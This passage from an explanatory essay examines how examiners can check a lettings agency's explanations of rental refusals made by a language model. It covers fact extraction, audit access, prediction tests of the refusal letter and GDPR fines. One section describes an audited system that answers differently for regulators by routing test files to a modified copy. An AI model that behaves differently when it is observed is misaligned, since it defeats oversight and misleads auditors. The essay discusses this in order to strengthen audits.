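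In the rental case, the agency could give a model only the landlord's reference and the question "Does this letter report damage to the property?" If the reference does not mention the employment gap, the gap cannot affect the answer. This is a stronger guarantee than a 50-run test could give. But the agency still can't see how the model interprets a sentence such as "The flat needed some attention afterwards", so it should send unclear answers to a person.

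### What remains opaque

The redesign moves the unexplained part of the decision from the verdict to the extraction. A model can include a judgment in an extracted fact by writing "unstable employment" instead of "not working, March to October". A prompt in *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason with rules, guards against this by instructing GPT-5-mini to extract the facts from immigration appeals without applying the law or revealing the outcome. The prompt calls for a coherent description instead of a list. Fixed fields for numbers and dates would leave the rental model less room for emphasis.

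Models can also invent text while extracting it. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) used Gemini Flash 2.0 to extract factual statements from criminal judgments and reported occasional invented text even at temperature zero, particularly around special characters and unusual legal terms. The agency can have the model return the exact words behind each fact and use code to check that they appear in the file.

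That check does not catch a real figure used in the wrong way. Suppose the applicant returned to work four months ago and the model averages income over the past year. Four payslips of £2,300 spread over twelve months give £767 a month, so the employment gap affects the decision again, this time through the arithmetic. The agency has to define income precisely, for example as the pay on the latest payslip. It can then remove the gap from the file and rerun the extraction. If the extracted income changes, the model is not following the definition.

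A model that extracts fewer facts is less likely to make a mistake in a given file. Rudin points out that if people make typing errors in 1% of COMPAS's 130 or more items, over half of the completed forms will contain a mistake. At the same error rate, and assuming that errors are independent, a model would make at least one mistake in about 39% of files if it extracted 50 fields, but in only 3% if it extracted just the three facts that the agency needs from the applicant's documents.

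Applicants can find many of the remaining mistakes themselves if the letter lists each extracted fact and its source, as in "We read your monthly income as £2,300 from your latest payslip." They know what they earn, so they can spot a wrong figure without understanding language models.

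## Checking an explanation from outside

The lettings agency ran the tests, chose which results to report and wrote the letter. If the applicant disputes the letter, someone outside the agency has to check whether it is true, such as a data protection authority, a court-appointed expert or the applicant's adviser. The agency may have good reasons not to help them.

### Explanations from an interested party

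Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. A company and the doctors who use its skin cancer software are in a cooperative setting, because both want the software to work. But a bank that explains a refusal has no incentive to reveal a weakness, because the recipient may use the explanation against it.

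The bank also has many explanations to choose from. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual. A bank could leave out every explanation that mentioned age and still send a correct one.

Methods that assign each fact a share of the decision leave just as much room for choice. Four of them produced markedly different results for the same person and model. In another test, the explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels. Earlier researchers had also warned that a simplified explanation can match a model's decisions closely and still hide a bias.

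Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can prove that the bank chose the wrong explanation. This is convincing for explanations that assign each factor a share of the decision, because the shares depend on the method's assumptions, but less so for the agency's sentence about an income of £2,500, which anyone who can run the system can test. The agency has more freedom in what it omits. It could edit 20 facts and report only the two results that suit it, so the examiner has to choose the tests.

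Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner who can query a system should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly. Direct tests are the better way to look for discrimination, which an agency is unlikely to disclose. But the applicant has a right to an accurate explanation, and those tests would not show whether the letter was accurate.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the examiner can check | What remains open |
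|---|---|---|
| The letter alone | Whether it is specific, consistent and right about facts the applicant knows | What caused the refusal |
| The stored record | Whether the model received the data and rules that the letter mentions | Whether they affected the answer |
| New runs | Whether changes to the file have the effects that the letter implies | Whether the examiner is testing the system that applicants face |
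| The model's weights | The effect of edits inside the model, without relying on the provider | What code or people did with the output |

An examiner who has only the letter can look for contradictions, like the good credit score that accompanied the refused phone contract. Applicants can also compare letters. If the agency refused one person for earning only 2.4 times the rent and accepted another who earned 2.3 times the rent, the first letter is at least incomplete.

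An examiner can learn more from the records of many decisions than from a single record. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes a method that derives explanations from a system's past outputs without running it again. Patterns in those outputs can point the examiner to a suspicious factor, but they are only correlations, and it would take new runs to confirm that the factor affects the decisions.

Data protection authorities can demand more information than applicants can. Article 58 of the GDPR, which the Court of Justice of the European Union cites in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, lets an authority obtain all the information it needs from the controller and from any processor (a company that handles data on the controller's behalf). The clause does not mention new runs of the model, but an authority could argue that it needs their results.

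The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's training and test data, and in limited circumstances to its source code. According to *Rule of Thumb*, this access does not normally let them give the model new inputs. For a prompted system, testing new inputs would be more useful than inspecting the training data, because the model did not learn the agency's criteria from that data and new runs would show how it decides.

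*Access Denied* (2025) proposes that an audited organisation should have to justify any restriction on auditors' access, and that commercial interests alone should not be enough justification. It would protect privacy by controlling what auditors publish rather than what they see.

#### Making sure it is the same system

Even with permission to run queries, the examiner may not be testing the real system. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies platforms that change their answers only for a regulator. The agency could do this by sending the examiner's files to a copy of the system that lacks the instruction about reliability.

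Where the law allows it, the examiner can submit some test files as ordinary applications. The examiner can also include past applications whose outcomes the applicants have reported. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues warn against relying on public data for such checks, because a platform could easily prepare for them.

Audits also go wrong when an algorithm changes during a study, promised data arrives late or never, or shared data contains errors, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases of each. The examiner should therefore keep rerunning the original rental file to detect unannounced changes, as the agency can.

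#### What the weights add

An examiner with the weights can run the model independently and edit its activations, but reading the activations may add little. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. They gave it three tools for reading activations, including sparse and natural language autoencoders. The agent predicted no better with any of these tools than it did from the conversation alone.

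The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agent alter activations, so their result is not evidence against tests that do, such as the one that neutralised the health direction.

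### Testing what the letter predicts

The prediction test that Mayne, Kang and colleagues applied to models' self-explanations can also be useful for the agency's letter. It measures what researchers call simulatability, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases, without the explanation and then with it. An examiner can adapt the test to the letter:

1. Write new variants of the file, without consulting the agency.
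2. Record whether the letter implies refusal or approval for each variant, and have the agency confirm these predictions or object to them.
3. Run the original and every variant 30 times, in alternating order.
4. Count a variant as refused if at least 21 runs end in refusal, and as approved if at most 9 do. Set the others aside as unclear.
5. Compare the letter's score with that of a simple baseline.

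The limits of 21 and 9 are the points at which the 95% interval no longer includes an even split. Suppose the examiner writes 48 variants and 8 turn out unclear. The other 40 might give these results, which are illustrative:

| Prediction from the letter | Model refused | Model approved |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 22 | 4 |
| Approval | 2 | 12 |

Predictions based on the letter are correct for 34 of 40 variants, or 85%, with an interval of about 71 to 93%. The baseline, always predicting "refuse", is correct for 24. The two methods disagree only on the 14 variants for which the letter implies approval, and the letter is correct on 12 of those. If the letter were no better than the baseline, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1.3% of the time. By the formula that Mayne, Kang and colleagues used, the letter scores (34 − 24)/(40 − 24), or 62.5%, because it reduces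 the number of errors from 16 to 6.

"Always refuse" is an easy baseline to beat, though. Someone who had read the handbook but not the letter might get 30 variants right by applying the income rule. Reading the letter would then prevent only 4 of the remaining 10 errors.

The vague letter about an "overall assessment" would do no better than the baseline, since it gives no reason to expect that any variant would be approved. The late-payment letter would do worse on files where only the late payment had changed, because it implies that the model would approve those files, but the model would usually refuse them.

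The examiner should also check the six wrong predictions for patterns. If the four applications that were unexpectedly approved all included a warm reference from a previous landlord, the agency left something important out of its letter. If the two that were unexpectedly refused both had foreign names, the examiner should run a much larger test for discrimination. A letter can score well and still omit a factor that none of the variants changed.

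The score also misses the letter's claim about the employment gap. Without the gap, the model refused 44% of the time, so that variant would usually be among the unclear ones. To check the claim, the examiner has to compare refusal rates with and without the gap. Karvonen and colleagues also compared rates, but they counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if by at most 15. They discarded results in between, which would include the 38-point change from removing the gap. Discarding such results is reasonable for a benchmark, but not when an applicant's case depends on the gap.

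#### Choosing the variants and the predictor

The choice of variants can make the test too easy or meaningless. If 38 of the 40 ended in refusal, "always refuse" would score 95% and leave the letter almost no room to do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues warn that changing one fact at a time misses combinations, while very different cases test something other than the explanation. Making the applicant a self-employed diver would test how the model treats irregular income, which the letter does not cover. The researchers used real cases close to the original, with a mix of outcomes.

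The predictor can also distort the result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both people and language models in this role. Language models are cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can make predictions without using the explanation. A model asked to predict a rental decision might decide the application itself, and if it were similar to the agency's model, it could score well whatever the letter said. In an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. For a legal check, a person should derive the predictions from the letter before seeing any results.

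### How many variants, and who pays

Ten variants are too few to show that the letter predicts better than the baseline. If the letter were right about nine and the baseline about six, with all three differences in the letter's favour, there would still be a one in four chance of all three favouring the same side by luck. Forty variants are enough for a letter as informative as the one in the example, but the examiner might need about 200 to confirm that a weaker letter beats the baseline by 10 percentage points.

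Computing costs are small. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent investigate thousands of unexpected behaviours, running 5 to 15 experiments on each for about $1 to $2. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two parameters. A rental file is longer, but if each run uses 5,000 tokens of input, at the $5 per million that Karvonen and colleagues give for Claude Opus, the 1,440 runs of the 48 variants would cost about $36.

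Writing 48 consistent files with matching payslips takes an expert much longer and would cost far more. An applicant can hardly afford that in a dispute over one flat. The agency chose the system, so it should pay, as long as it doesn't choose the expert or the variants. An authority could also spread the cost by checking a sample of letters, since the agency uses the same model and prompt for every applicant.

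None of this is possible once the provider has retired the model. The examiner then has only the agency's stored tests, which come from the party being challenged. Another model is a poor substitute. Bordt and colleagues compared two credit models that had made the same decision about a person, and fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one also worked for the other.

An agency that expects a dispute should therefore let an outsider choose and run variants before the model's retirement date. If it doesn't, the authority should not assume that the agency's letter is accurate just because nobody can now disprove it.

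### Enforcement so far

European authorities have fined companies for failing to explain automated refusals. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by Hamburg's data protection authority, reports a fine of €492,000 against a financial company. The company had used software to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings, and did not give them sufficient information when they asked for reasons. The authority reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures, and the company accepted it. Thomas Fuchs, the authority's head, said that an organisation that uses software to make decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in a way people can understand.

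In a similar case in May 2023, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 over an automated credit card refusal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that in September 2025 Austria's authority instead restricted processing by the credit agency KSV1870, after an energy supplier had rejected a customer because of an automated score. The authority also ordered both companies to disclose information.

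Uber has appealed the largest fine, so it is not final. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch authority fined Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about automated decisions, but it based that finding on the GDPR's rules for general notices, not on the right to have a particular decision explained.

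None of these reports mentions a language model. The May 2026 ruling on the humanities grants did concern one, but it rested on constitutional rights and DOGE's lack of authority, not on a duty to explain.

The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) penalised missing or insufficient information, which it could establish by reading the company's replies. A wrong reason in a fluent letter would be harder to catch, because an authority would have to rerun the system. HmbBfDI does not report having done so.

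### What the provider has to supply

The agency can answer an examiner only if other companies give it what it needs. Many agencies would buy tenant-screening software from a company that built it on another company's model. The software company might write the system prompt, and the agency might never see it.

Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a company that builds an application on a third-party language model must obtain the model developer's documentation "to the extent possible" and pass it on to its customers. Developers should also explain how to monitor the system and how to analyse an output that influenced a particular decision. A developer may withhold trade secrets, but it must cite the legal basis and provide enough information in another form to meet its duties.

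| What the examiner needs | Who holds it | Duty to pass it on under the August draft |
|---|---|---|
| The system's known limits and intended uses | Provider | Yes, if the provider offers the system for such decisions |
| A method for finding the main factors behind an output | Provider, if one exists | "As appropriate" |
| The system prompt | Agency or software company | Not expressly |
| The same model version for new runs | Provider | Not in the developer rules |

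A provider that forbids such uses may owe no documentation. The software company would then have nothing to pass on, and "to the extent possible" would excuse it. The draft also makes some allowance for the agency, which has to disclose details such as the version number only if it receives them. But the agency must still disclose the principal reasons, even if the provider caused the gap in its information.

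Documentation would not be enough, since general instructions can't show why the system refused a particular applicant. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act has the same limit. It requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the systems' capabilities, limitations and accuracy. Bordt and colleagues, who examined a draft of the article, read it as requiring transparency about how a system works overall, not a complete trace of each output.

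Before it uses the system, the agency should therefore negotiate for what the rules leave out. Its contract should give it the full prompt, advance notice of a model's retirement and permission for an outside examiner to run tests. A small agency may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, which is a reason to put them in the rules. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, argued at Colorado's October hearing that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

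US courts are also considering claims against vendors themselves. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the software company Workday must answer claims that its product unlawfully discriminated in screening out people who had applied to other companies. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether AI scores of job applicants trigger duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they do, applicants could demand their data from the company that scored them and dispute errors there, without waiting for the employer to obtain the information.
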